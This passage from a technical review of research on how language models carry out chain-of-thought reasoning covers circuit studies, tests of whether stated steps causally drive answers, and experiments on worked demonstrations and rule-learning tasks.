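| End marker (counts as 0) | 5 | 5 − 5 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 8 | 8 − 5 + 1 = 4 | 1 | 1 |

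The final 1 means that the number of ones is odd. Cabannes and colleagues call this arrangement an iteration head, although it uses two heads. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes an iteration head as attending to the model's own earlier output. In the original circuit, however, the heads attend to the end marker and the input, and the last result reaches the next pass without attention.

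The evidence is causal. Accuracy stayed perfect when the researchers forced the heads to attend only to the expected positions, and it fell almost to chance when they blocked either head's link. The account predicts that the two heads should work for other loops, since only the last step depends on the task. To test this, the researchers trained a model to copy lists, then retrained only its second feed-forward layer on parity. The model reached 100 per cent accuracy within 20 passes through the parity data.

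A model can write correct chains without this circuit. In some models with a narrow residual stream, the second head attended only to every other item, and the first layer stored neighbouring items together. A single-layer transformer also learned to write correct parity chains, so it must have used a different method. A list with one token per item and a clear end marker is also much tidier than a word problem, where the model has to work out what the next step is. Pan and colleagues conclude that the field still lacks a unified mechanistic theory of multi-step reasoning.

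### Words, probabilities and active neurons

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took a broader, less detailed approach in *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*. They compared prompts with and without written reasoning in six models of 2 to 70 billion parameters, on nine datasets covering arithmetic, common sense and symbol manipulation.

Words for time and actions in the models' chains tended to match those in the demonstrations, while numbers in arithmetic problems came more from the question. The researchers also measured how closely each output followed a typical pattern of quantities, an operation, a result and a closing statement of the answer. On GSM8K, they tried the usual demonstrations and ones written for other datasets. Prompts whose outputs followed the pattern more closely also produced higher accuracy. The correlations ranged from 0.75 to 0.92 across the five reported models, and four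 were statistically significant. But demonstrations written for another dataset, such as one about sport, may lower accuracy on arithmetic for reasons other than format. The measure also requires the finished output, so it can't be used to predict accuracy in advance unless someone first predicts how closely the model will follow the pattern.

With a chain of thought, the models gave higher probabilities to the phrase "answer is" and the words that followed, and they were less uncertain when choosing between fixed options. This may simply be because a finished chain often already contains the answer.

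The third finding is that the number of active neurons, the individual units inside feed-forward layers, differs between chains and direct answers. In Llama 3.1 70B, an average of about 790,000 neurons were active during chains on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, compared with 820,000 during direct answers. The largest differences were in the last third of the layers, where chains reduced activity on tasks with open-ended answers and increased it on tasks with fixed options. Yang and colleagues suggest that reasoning narrows the search on open-ended tasks and helps the model weigh every option on the others. However, the averages are taken over different texts, whole sentences for a chain and a few words for a direct answer, so the wording alone could change which neurons are active.

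All three findings are correlations, since the researchers changed prompts but never intervened on activations. They acknowledge that their evidence does not establish causes.

### Changing a step to see whether the answer follows

A chain is faithful if it reflects how the model produced the answer. Suppose a model solves the problem about Ana's pens by writing "3 boxes of 4 pens make 12", and an experimenter changes 12 to 14 before the model continues. If the answer changes from 7 to 9, the model used the written number, but if it stays 7, the model got the answer another way. The latter also happened without any editing in the cipher experiments of Prabhakar and colleagues, where GPT-4 sometimes wrote a wrong letter and still gave the right word.

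Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, ran this kind of test on both the text and the activations. Their prompts contained facts about invented names, such as "The owner of Blim is Drok" and "The guard of Drok is Fesk". When asked for the guard of Blim's owner, the model wrote "Drok" as its first step and "Fesk" as its answer. The prompt also gave the guard of another name, Plon. The researchers copied activations from a run whose first step was "Plon" into the original run at the word "Drok". If the model uses the step, its answer should change to Plon's guard. Naming the expected answer in advance makes this a stricter test than counting any change in the answer.

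In Qwen3-4B, patching activations at layer 8 of 36 produced the predicted answer 76.9 per cent of the time, compared with 11.3 per cent when the same activations were patched into random positions. Editing the written word instead produced it 88.2 per cent of the time, and Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the model relies on its steps. But part of the gap may arise because patching understates that reliance, since a patch at layer 8 leaves the original word intact in the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it.

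The smaller Qwen3-1.7B gave the predicted answer 54.8 per cent of the time. Its rate fell from 68.4 per cent on problems with two lookups to 29.7 per cent on problems with six, while the larger model's stayed between 75 and 79 per cent. The rates for both models include only chains that were correct and in the required format, which left 120 of 250 problems for the smaller model and 224 for the larger.

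Mathematics problems offer more ways round a written step. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, scored single steps in chains from eleven models with between 1.5 billion and 1.1 trillion weights. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately afterwards, and measured the probability of its original answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too:

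$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\,|p_{11} - p_{10}| + |p_{01} - p_{00}|\,\right)$$

In each $p$, the first digit is 1 if the earlier steps are intact and 0 if they are changed, and the second digit indicates the same for the step being tested. Suppose changing that step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, but from 0.40 to 0.10 when they are changed. The score is then (0.02 + 0.30)/2 = 0.16. Testing the step only with the earlier steps intact would have made it look almost useless, although the model can use it when the earlier steps are wrong.

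On MATH, a set of competition problems, more than 30 per cent of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60 per cent of those written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. Even steps in which a model checked its own work could have almost no effect. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps in chains from Nemotron3-Super-120B left accuracy largely the same, while deleting high-scoring steps reduced it quickly. The score can therefore predict which steps can be removed from a finished chain without losing much accuracy.

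Zhao and colleagues also looked for an internal sign that a model uses a step. They subtracted the average activation of low-scoring steps from that of high-scoring ones, then added the resulting vector to steps whose altered numbers the model had ignored. In a distilled Qwen model on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), this made 55 per cent of the right answers wrong, compared with 4 per cent for a random vector. The reverse test, in which they tried to make a model ignore an error it had followed, is less convincing. For a Nemotron model on AIME, the vector corrected 91 per cent of the answers, but a random one corrected 77 per cent.

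The link between a chain and its answer can also change during training. Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on small symbolic tasks. Early in training, the models often gave right answers after skipping or contradicting the required steps. Later, their steps and answers became consistent. On a task that required finding the one item with two given properties, however, a trained model wrote the correct steps for 93 per cent of new problems but gave the right answer to only 1 per cent.

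It is therefore unsafe to treat a chain as a description of the mechanism. The last forward pass can use the question as well as the chain, and none of the computation inside a pass appears in the text. The lookup experiments suggest that altering the line about Ana's pens would usually change the answer to 9. But the answer could plausibly stay at 7 if the model can work out 4 × 3 − 5 directly from the question in one pass, which it may not be able to do for a chain of six lookups.

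### Sentences that set the direction of a chain

A step can also matter without affecting an immediate answer. "Let me convert this to decimal first" contains no result, but it may determine the next twenty sentences. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured such effects by removing a sentence, having the model write 100 new continuations from that point, and comparing the final answers with those from continuations that kept the sentence. They counted only continuations in which the model replaced the removed sentence with one that had a different meaning.

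They used 20 chains by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. By this measure, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt mattered more than calculations. When the researchers instead forced the model to answer immediately, calculations mattered most. In one problem, the model was heading for the wrong answer until it proposed a different method in its thirteenth sentence, which sharply raised the chance of a correct final answer. Forcing an immediate answer did not reveal that sentence's importance. Some of the steps that Zhao and colleagues classify as decorative may therefore have shaped the text that came after them.

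Bogdan and colleagues also found "receiver heads", attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences, often plans, doubts and checks. Removing 512 of the model's 1,920 heads, chosen for this behaviour, cut accuracy on 32 MATH problems from 64.1 to 27.7 per cent, while removing 512 other heads from the same layers cut it to 37.3 per cent. The gap between the two results is statistically significant, but it appeared only when more than a quarter of all heads were removed. Removing 128 of either kind made no significant difference.

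### Heads that appear through reasoning training

Models such as DeepSeek-R1 learn to reason partly through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt many problems and training makes successful attempts more likely. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions. At regular intervals during training, they estimated which attention heads belonged to the circuit behind the model's answers and looked for heads that had newly joined it.

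In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, fine-tuning added many heads, most of which remained to the end of training. Reinforcement learning added fewer, and these came and went as the reward rose and fell. Some of the new heads may reflect how the model opens an answer rather than how it reasons, because the method compares how the two versions of a model begin their answers. A reasoning model might start with "Okay, so I have this problem", and the original with "To determine the".

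The interventions gave mixed results. Park and colleagues switched off between five and ten new heads in two distilled models. In the model with 1.5 billion weights, accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell from 26.6 to 16.6 per cent. In the one with 7 billion, it rose from 43.3 to 46.6 per cent, and on the 2024 contest from 40.0 to 53.3. Each contest has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. The researchers also halved the output, in the original model, of heads that had appeared during reinforcement learning on GSM8K. Accuracy fell from 13.3 to 3.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME but rose from 56 to 63 per cent on MATH. We therefore can't predict whether removing a head will help or hurt just from knowing that it appeared through reasoning training.

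These experiments also don't show whether reasoning models contain the older circuits. Park and colleagues select heads that become active during training, and Bogdan and colleagues select heads with concentrated attention. Neither criterion identifies iteration heads or the overlapping heads that Dutta and colleagues found in Llama-2. About two-thirds of the heads in the original models' circuits stayed active after distillation, but their function could have changed.

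To test this directly, researchers could give a model trained by reinforcement learning a long parity problem and look for a head whose attention moves to the next input item each time the model writes a new result. If the explanation from small models also holds for this model, blocking that head should make the running results wrong from that point on, while the chain keeps its usual format.

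## Worked solutions as demonstrations: what the examples contribute

A large model often reasons when the prompt tells it to, so a worked demonstration is useful only if it adds something to that instruction. It might show the model how to lay out an answer, indicate which of its existing skills to use, or give it information it lacks. Most experiments on this question damage the demonstrations in a specific way and measure how far accuracy falls.

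### Changing the numbers, the equations or the words

In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) divided written reasoning into symbols (on GSM8K, the numbers), patterns (the equations) and text (the words around them). They altered one of these in every demonstration and tested the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. In one demonstration, Shawn has 5 toys and gets 2 from each parent. Its solution first gives the number of new toys, 4, and ends with "5 + 4 = 9".

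| Solutions in the demonstrations | GSM8K accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| None (direct answering) | 10.1 |
| Intact | 27.4 |
| Greek letters for numbers, as in "α + λ = π" | 25.7 |
| Wrong equations, such as 5 + 3 = 7 | 24.4 |
| Odd word order ("With 5 toys, Shawn started") | 23.2 |
| Words without equations | 21.5 |
| Other people and objects than in the question (Teddy's cookies) | 16.6 |
| Equations without words | 10.0 |

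The model kept most of its gain over direct answering even when the worked examples contained equations such as "α + λ = π", which can't teach arithmetic. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh conclude that the steps mainly show the model what to write, rather than how to solve the problem.

The other tasks complicate this. One asked whether a sentence about an athlete was plausible, and the worked solutions named the athlete's sport and the sport the activity belongs to. Naming the wrong sport in the demonstrations cut accuracy from 93.7 to 46.0 per cent, below chance and far below the 71.1 per cent for direct answering. Perhaps the model can treat a wrong sum as an isolated error, whereas a wrong sport breaks the rule that connects the solution to the answer. On a sorting task, replacing single digits with two-digit numbers raised accuracy from 60.6 to 80.0 per cent, possibly because it made the task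 clearer.

### Solutions that don't lead to the answer

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote the solutions more drastically in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They tested text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K problems. In one demonstration, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, they eat 35, and the question is how many are left. The table gives shortened versions of the solution.

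| Version | Solution in the demonstration | Accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 39 | 15.4 |
| Valid | 32 + 42 = 74 in total, and 74 − 35 = 39 are left | 48.5 |
| Invalid | The sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah. 10 + 35 = 45, and 45 − 6 = 39 are left | 39.5 |
| Out of order | After eating 32 + 42 = 74, they had 32 left. Leah first had 74 − 35 = 39 | 23.1 |
| Irrelevant | Patricia's hair must reach 19 + 31 = 50 inches, so it must grow 50 − 29 = 21 more | 11.0 |

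The 6 in the invalid solution isn't derived from anything. Even so, when the model answered correctly after such demonstrations, its own reasoning was almost always sound. Wang and colleagues stress that the model kept over 80 per cent of the accuracy it had with valid demonstrations, and infer that it had learned to reason before it saw the prompt.

Their comparison doesn't test telling the model to reason without giving it any demonstrations. Kojima and colleagues tested this with the same model, which scored 40.7 per cent. With valid worked demonstrations, it scored 48.7 per cent in their study and 48.5 in this one, so the two studies seem comparable, although the prompts and the sample of problems differ a little. Compared with the instruction alone, the invalid demonstrations added nothing and the valid ones added about 8 points. Sound reasoning in the demonstrations may therefore account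 for little of the total gain over direct answering, but for most of what the demonstrations contribute.

The irrelevant solutions did worse than no reasoning. Wang and colleagues read 20 of the resulting chains and found that 15 had nothing to do with the question. The model evidently copied the loose connection between question and solution, though it hadn't copied the bad logic. Part of the loss could come from wrong final answers in the examples, such as 21 for Leah's chocolates. When the researchers made only the words irrelevant and kept the right numbers and answer, accuracy was 32.8 per cent.

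Averages hide some of the effect because differences in opposite directions cancel out. Only the valid prompt led to a right answer on 134 problems, and only the invalid prompt did on 62 others.

Altering the demonstrations had less effect on models with more training on reasoning. None of the alterations had much effect on Flan-PaLM, which Google had trained on worked solutions to both kinds of task in the study. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reused the invalid GSM8K demonstrations with ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose accuracy barely changed, at 79.2 and 89.5 per cent respectively.

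### Joining facts that training kept apart

It is hard to know what a commercial model had learned before it saw the demonstrations. Yin and Wang (2025) avoided this problem in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* by training small transformers on data they generated themselves.

In their data, letters have values, and fixed rules connect some of the letters. Suppose B is always A + 1 and C is always B + 2. The training sequences contain only fragments of this chain, such as A and B, mixed with unrelated letters and random values. In the test, the model receives a value for A and must write the whole chain. A demonstration might read "A=100, B=101, C=103". If the query starts with "A=105", the model should continue with "B=106, C=108".

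Without a demonstration, a three-layer transformer almost never wrote the right letters in the right order. But when it was given the correct chain up to a particular letter, its accuracy on that letter's value was almost perfect. It had learned the rules and lacked only the order in which to apply them. One demonstration greatly improved accuracy on the whole chain, while adding more either made no difference or slightly reduced it. The complete order never appeared in training, so the model can't have retrieved it from memory.

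The failure without demonstrations is partly due to the task's design. Unrelated letters often come between related ones in the training data, so a prompt containing only "A=105" gives the model little basis for predicting B next.

Yin and Wang explain the success with demonstrations as a short loop:

1. At each comma in the demonstration, a head in the first layer records the last two letters. The comma after "B=101" then holds both A and B.
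2. At the comma after "A=105", a head in the second layer finds the earlier comma that shows which letter follows A. The model writes "B".
3. At "B=", attention retrieves A's value from the current chain, and the model adds 1 to get 106.

The first two steps are a variant of the induction head. The loop explains both demonstrations and reasoning at the level of components. The model takes the order from the demonstration, the previous value from the chain, and the rule from its weights.

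The evidence for the loop consists of attention maps, probes and a proof that a two-layer transformer can carry it out. For the probes, Yin and Wang changed the value of one earlier letter and tried to read the new value off the model's activations. They succeeded 74 to 84 per cent of the time for the letter the rule depends on, and 2 to 12 per cent for other letters. They did not ablate the heads, so the evidence that the heads cause the behaviour is indirect.

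They also looked for the conditions under which the ability appears. The next table covers five-letter chains after training on fragments of up to three letters.

| Layers | Heads per layer | Whole chain correct, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 99.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 76.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 77.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.2 |

Yin and Wang conclude that the model needs at least two layers and two heads. Near-perfect accuracy does require both, but on this test one layer with two heads did as well as two layers with one head. The evidence that depth matters is stronger for sequences with unrelated letters mixed in, like those in training. On these, the two-layer model with one head reproduced the demonstrated order 87.0 per cent of the time, compared with only 13.8 per cent for the one-layer model with two heads.

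The other condition is the relative knowledge ratio, the length of the training fragments divided by the length of the full chain. Performance was weak below a ratio of about 0.3, which means fragments of three letters for a chain of ten, and improved sharply from there. Transformers with up to 36 layers showed the same pattern. As with the urns, nobody can calculate this ratio for a language model trained on ordinary text.

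If language models work similarly, wrong numbers in a demonstration should do little harm, while steps in the wrong order should do a lot. The older results fit this prediction. Wrong equations lowered PaLM's score by 3 points, and shuffled steps lowered text-davinci-002's by about 25. This evidence is only suggestive, because a word problem usually gives the model other clues about what to do next.

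### Strong models that gain almost nothing

Cheng and colleagues tested Qwen2.5, LLaMA 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral models, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and 5,000 from MATH. After correcting the scoring error described earlier, they compared prompts that only asked for reasoning with prompts that also included eight demonstrations, chosen at random or by one of six selection methods. The stronger models mostly did equally well or worse with demonstrations. Varying the number of demonstrations for two Qwen2.5 models produced occasional gains of around 0.2 points.

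Under the original scoring, the apparent benefit shrank step by step as the researchers blanked out the demonstrations' questions, then their solutions, and then the closing phrase "So the answer is". With everything blank, accuracy was back at the level without demonstrations.

Using better solutions as demonstrations helped only a little. Cheng and colleagues tried solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and by Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger model than the ones they tested. These generally beat the standard demonstrations but rarely beat using none. One exception was Qwen2.5-72B on MATH with six solutions from Qwen2.5-Max. Replacing half of the words in the demonstrations with "XXX" did not hurt that model, and attention maps for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B showed little attention to the demonstrations. Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore demonstrations.

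The claim that models ignore demonstrations is too strong, judging by the paper's own error counts. On GSM8K, LLaMA 3.1 8B made 183 errors without demonstrations and 182 with eight, but only 91 of the errors were the same. A model that ignored the demonstrations would have made the same errors both times. The demonstrations corrected 92 answers and spoiled 91, so a prediction of "no effect" would be right about overall accuracy but wrong about those 183 problems. This doesn't show that the model learned anything useful from the demonstrations, because any change to a prompt can flip some answers.

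Besides LLaMA 2 7B, the models that still benefited from demonstrations after the correction included LLaMA 3.2 1B and Qwen-7B. Size alone doesn't explain which models benefited, since the newer Qwen2.5 1.5B did best without demonstrations. Cheng and colleagues suggest that recent models have been trained on so many worked solutions that a few more in the prompt make no difference.

### Dozens of demonstrations for reasoning models

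Eight demonstrations may be too few to teach a strong model anything. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 128. Models trained to reason at length, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, improved with more demonstrations, while Llama 3.3 70B, which has no such training, could get worse. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the geometry problems in MATH rose from 66.2 per cent with 16 demonstrations to 73.1 per cent with 128, and its reasoning became 24 per cent shorter. These results don't contradict Cheng and colleagues, who compared some demonstrations with none rather than few with many.

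To test whether the solutions mattered, Chung and colleagues kept every question and answer but replaced all the solutions with a copy of the first one.

| Geometry accuracy, per cent | 16 demonstrations | 128 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, each with its own solution | 57.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, same solution throughout | 57.6 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, each with its own solution | 66.2 | 73.1 |
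| Qwen3-14B, same solution throughout | 67.0 | 70.6 |

They take the lower scores at 128 demonstrations as direct evidence that the models absorb procedures from the demonstrations, but the table supports a weaker claim. The smaller model gained 9.4 points from the extra demonstrations with proper solutions and 8.1 points with a single solution repeated, so most of the gain didn't depend on the solutions. For the larger model, about half of the gain did. The smaller model's 1.3-point gap is also less than the standard deviation of 1.4 points from shuffling 128 demonstrations on number theory problems. Since scoring required an exact match with the reference answer, some of the remaining gain could come from learning how to write answers.

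The effect of demonstration order is better evidence that strong models use the demonstrations. Chung and colleagues represented each demonstration as a vector and ordered the same set so that the path from vector to vector either bent gently or turned sharply. With 16 geometry demonstrations, GPT-5.2 scored 80.4 per cent in the gentle order and 72.7 per cent in the sharp one. With 128, the difference was only 0.6 points, and in the original order, increasing the number of demonstrations from 16 to 128 did not improve GPT-5.2's score.

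Demonstrations can also change how a model reasons without making it more accurate. *ReJump* (2025) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 up to three example solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The examples affected how often the models checked their work and backtracked more than they affected how the models broke problems down, but accuracy on MATH-500 did not consistently improve.

### Examples that models write themselves

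Chung and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B scored 35.6 per cent with 16 of its own geometry solutions as demonstrations and 23.6 per cent with 16 from the dataset, even though they had deliberately chosen solutions of its own with wrong final answers. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if demonstrations worked by supplying knowledge, because a model should then gain little from examples it wrote itself and most from correct solutions by experts. The researchers argue that a model can more easily follow its own style of reasoning. But a model's own solutions don't always work better. On number theory, Qwen3-8B did better with a stronger model's solutions than with its own when it had 16 demonstrations (86.3 against 83.6 per cent), and worse when it had 128 (81.2 against 88.5).

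Gwak, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Example, but the Process*, separated the effect of an example from the effect of writing it. In the integrated condition, the model wrote a problem similar to the query, along with its answer, and then answered the query, all in one response. In the decoupled condition, the researchers pasted an example the model had written earlier into a new prompt. Neither kind of example included a worked solution, and the models answered without a chain of thought. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 scored 48.8 per cent with no example, 49.1 with a pasted example and 57.9 when it wrote the example in the same response.

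When Gwak and colleagues pasted the examples from GPT-4o's integrated responses into new prompts, accuracy on MATH was 33.7 per cent, compared with 37.9 in the integrated condition, so the quality of the examples alone doesn't explain the gain. They conclude that the benefit comes from creating the problem. Another control suggests that much of it comes from writing out relevant text, whether or not the model composed it. GPT-4o scored 32.6 per cent with a pasted example and 35.9 when it first had to copy the example out, which closes almost two-thirds of the gap to the integrated condition.

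According to the serial-computation account, this is because the integrated prompt puts the query before the invented problem, so the model can work on the query during the forward passes that generate the example. The text still has to be relevant, since writing 50 random letters raised Llama 3.3 70B's GSM8K accuracy by only about 1 point, compared with 2.5 for a real example.

If an invented example mostly serves as a substitute for a chain of thought, it should help less when the model also writes out its reasoning. Inventing an example raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on MATH by 4.0 points when the model answered directly and by 0.8 points when it used a chain of thought. The gain was thus 3.2 points smaller with a chain of thought, and it was also smaller in log-odds.

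### Format, existing skills or new information

The format explanation fits the stronger models that Cheng and colleagues tested, whose apparent gain disappeared with fair scoring. It doesn't fit LLaMA 2 7B, which still gained. It also can't explain why text-davinci-002 did worse with the demonstration about Patricia's hair than with no reasoning at all, since that demonstration has the usual layout and a clearly marked answer.

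The idea that demonstrations select an existing skill explains more. It fits the small effect of using Greek letters or invalid steps in the demonstrations, and it predicts that a model will gain nothing from demonstrations when the question alone identifies the skill. The fragment experiment is evidence against a strict version of this idea. The small transformers had never seen the complete order, so they had no finished procedure to select. They had learned a general routine for following a demonstrated order, but they had to get the order itself from the demonstrations.

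Demonstrations should therefore help even strong models when the prompt contains something that training could not have taught them. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to name the word two steps to the right of another in a network of fruit names. GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80 per cent with 32 demonstrations and reasoning turned off. Demonstrations may also help with unfamiliar conventions. In *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), a benchmark of questions about clock and calendar time, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy rose from 12.0 per cent without demonstrations to 36.8 with two and 41.4 with eight. GPT-5-nano seemed to do worse with eight demonstrations than with two, but the runs through commercial interfaces were missing 88 of 500 answers with eight demonstrations and 22 with two, and the researchers counted these as wrong.

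The way a model fails without a worked demonstration might predict how much one would help. If the model's steps are sound and only the layout is wrong, a demonstration should add nothing under fair scoring. If, like the small transformers, the model gets each step right but can't determine which step comes next, a single demonstration of the right order should help a great deal. If the model hasn't learned the rule for a step, copying an order is less likely to help, and the demonstrations would have to reveal the rule itself.

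## Rule-learning tasks on which reasoning lowered accuracy

When only the demonstrations reveal the rule, reasoning ought to help, since the model can propose a rule, check it against the examples and then apply it to the query. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, found that asking for reasoning usually made answers worse. They tested 16 language models on 8,594 questions from nine datasets in which a definite rule connects inputs with outputs. One question about lists of numbers has these demonstrations:

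- [81, 18, 0, 41, 0, 89] → [41, 0, 89]
- [43, 47, 41, 83, 0, 22] → [22]
- [20, 89, 0, 53, 73] → [53, 73]

The query is [18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93]. The rule is to keep everything after the first zero, so the answer is [53, 40, 93].

Both prompts used the same demonstrations, which contained no worked reasoning. One prompt asked for the answer without any explanation, and the other asked the model to reason first. Accuracy averaged 5.10 percentage points higher with direct answering, which means 20.42 per cent more correct answers.

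| Dataset | Task | Direct answering, per cent | Chain of thought, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEN | Complete a row of symbols | 17.25 | 7.37 |
| MiniARC | Transform a small coloured grid | 17.11 | 10.36 |
| 1D-ARC | Transform a single row of cells | 41.30 | 34.93 |
| List Function | Transform a list of numbers | 44.58 | 38.80 |
| COGS | Translate sentences into a formal notation | 19.73 | 14.88 |
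| MiniSCAN | Translate between invented languages | 20.88 | 17.18 |
| SALT | Translate English into an invented language | 37.72 | 34.15 |
| SCAN | Turn commands into sequences of actions | 62.79 | 60.04 |
| ARC | Transform a coloured grid | 10.01 | 7.50 |

Reasoning lowered accuracy in 126 of the 142 combinations of model and dataset. Even strong models lost accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 lost 6.8 points on average, a sixth of its correct answers, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B lost 4.9 points, nearly a third of its correct answers. Two more elaborate reasoning prompts, ReAct and Tree-of-Thought, lowered accuracy further, to 8.02 and 9.64 points below direct answering.

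Most of these questions are unanswerable without demonstrations, so a model would score close to zero on them with or without reasoning. The interaction between demonstrations and reasoning is therefore roughly equal to the change in accuracy from adding reasoning when demonstrations are present, about −5 points. Adding the separate gains from demonstrations and reasoning would have predicted no loss.

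The researchers varied the number of demonstrations from 3 to 15 on COGS and List Function, and the gap widened as the number grew. This could be partly because more demonstrations raise accuracy. If reasoning always made a model lose a sixth of its right answers, the loss in percentage points would grow as its accuracy rose.

### Sonnets, countdowns and reasoning moved to the front

Zheng and colleagues first suspected that a chain of thought harms in-context learning by separating the answer from the demonstrations. To test this contextual-distance explanation, they had six models write meaningless text before answering. The models either recited one to eight of Shakespeare's sonnets or counted down to one from a number between 50 and 400, which put roughly 150 to 1,200 tokens between the demonstrations and the answer. Accuracy generally fell as the text got longer, except with the countdown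 on COGS, where models often refused to count down from 200 or 400.

On MiniARC and COGS, models were more accurate after meaningless text than after their own reasoning, even when the meaningless text was longer. Distance therefore can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, and something in the reasoning itself must have contributed to it.

In another test, the researchers removed the final answers from the models' chains, placed the reasoning before the demonstrations, and had the models answer directly. Accuracy was much higher than with an ordinary chain but still below plain direct answering. This fits the distance explanation, but moving mistaken reasoning to the start of the prompt may also make it easier to ignore. The sonnet test has a similar weakness, because reciting a poem adds a second task as well as distance. A cleaner control would put the sonnet in the prompt, between the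 demonstrations and the query, so that the model only has to read it.

### Finding a rule and applying it

The next experiment tested finding a rule and applying it separately, since a model must do both when it reasons about these questions. In one prompt, six models received the demonstrations and had to state the rule. In another, they received the correct rule and had to apply it to the query. On both datasets, List Function and MiniSCAN, the models were worse at finding rules than at applying them.

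*MatheMagic* (2025), a benchmark that changes the rules of arithmetic, supports this result. Most models did better when given only the rule than when given only 512 examples. The rules that models proposed usually reproduced the examples but rarely matched the true rule.

On MiniSCAN, models using a chain of thought were right more often than expected from their separate results at stating and applying the rules. In this dataset, "schwuen" might translate as "bleently", and "schwuen glaently" as "bleently bleently bleently", so "glaently" means "repeat three times". The models passed both tests, stating the right rules and correctly applying rules they were given, in only 5.32 per cent of cases, but they gave the right answer 16.65 per cent of the time with a chain of thought. So at least two-thirds of the right answers came from questions on which the model had failed one or both tests.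 On List Function, the two percentages were close.

The rules in this comparison came from a separate prompt that did not include the query, so a model may sometimes have found the rule while reasoning about the query but missed it when asked for the rule alone. Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged the MiniSCAN rules, but this is a smaller concern because it agreed with human judges 97.22 per cent of the time.

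Individual chains also show the mismatch. On the list question above, Llama 3.1 405B wrote that the rule was to find numbers larger than the next one and keep the next one, skipping zeros. Its Python function for this rule returns [89, 21, 53, 40] for the query, but the model gave the correct answer, [53, 40, 93]. The function also fails on the second demonstration, returning [41, 22] instead of [22], so running it on the demonstrations would have revealed the mistake.

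### The case for two routes

Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model can reach its answer by two routes at once. It can state a rule and apply it (the explicit route), and it can work from the demonstrations without stating a rule, as it does when it answers directly (the implicit route). In their account, reasoning lowers accuracy because the stated rules are often wrong and the length of the chain weakens the implicit route, although that route still produces many correct answers when the stated rule is wrong.

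To estimate how much each route contributes, the researchers took the questions that models answered correctly with a chain of thought. Among these, cases where the model stated the wrong rule but its direct answer was right were more common than cases where it stated the right rule but its direct answer was wrong, by a factor of 7.5 on List Function and 3.6 on MiniSCAN. The researchers present these figures as practical estimates, since they did not measure either route inside a model.

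The ratios are weaker evidence than they look. Let $d$ be the share of questions that a model answers correctly without a chain, and $r$ the share for which it states the right rule. In any set of questions,

$$\text{share}(\text{rule wrong, direct right}) - \text{share}(\text{rule right, direct wrong}) = d - r$$

The ratio must therefore be above one whenever direct answering succeeds more often than stating the rule, whatever happens during the chain. If the two kinds of success were unrelated, the ratio would be

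$$\frac{d\,(1-r)}{r\,(1-d)}$$

On MiniSCAN, $d$ was 20.88 per cent across all 16 models and $r$ was at least 5.32 per cent across the six, which gives a ratio of at most about 4.7. The comparison is rough because the models differ and the published ratio covers only questions that the chain got right, but a ratio of 3.6 could easily arise without a second route.

A model can also reach the right answer after stating a wrong rule because that rule happens to produce the right answer. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle whose intended rule is to output the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead proposed finding the rarest values, sorting them and returning the second smallest, which happened to fit the demonstrations and give the right answer. The model followed the rule it had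 stated, so there is no need to assume that it reached the answer by a hidden route.

One of Zheng and colleagues' MiniSCAN examples has a related problem. The query contains only one translatable word, repeated several times, along with words that reorder or copy it. The right answer is "gloiark" six times, so a wrong rule about word order would not change it. The list example is harder to dismiss, because the stated function would produce a list in a completely different form from the one in the answer.

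### Testing for the same internal route

Two unrelated methods can produce the same answer. To show that a chain of thought uses the same computation as direct answering, an experimenter would have to change that computation inside the model and predict the new answer.

With an open model such as Llama 3.1 8B, the experiment could go like this:

1. Find the attention heads that carry the rule when the model answers list questions directly, using the method for function vectors described earlier.
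2. Collect chains in which the model states a wrong rule but gives the right answer.
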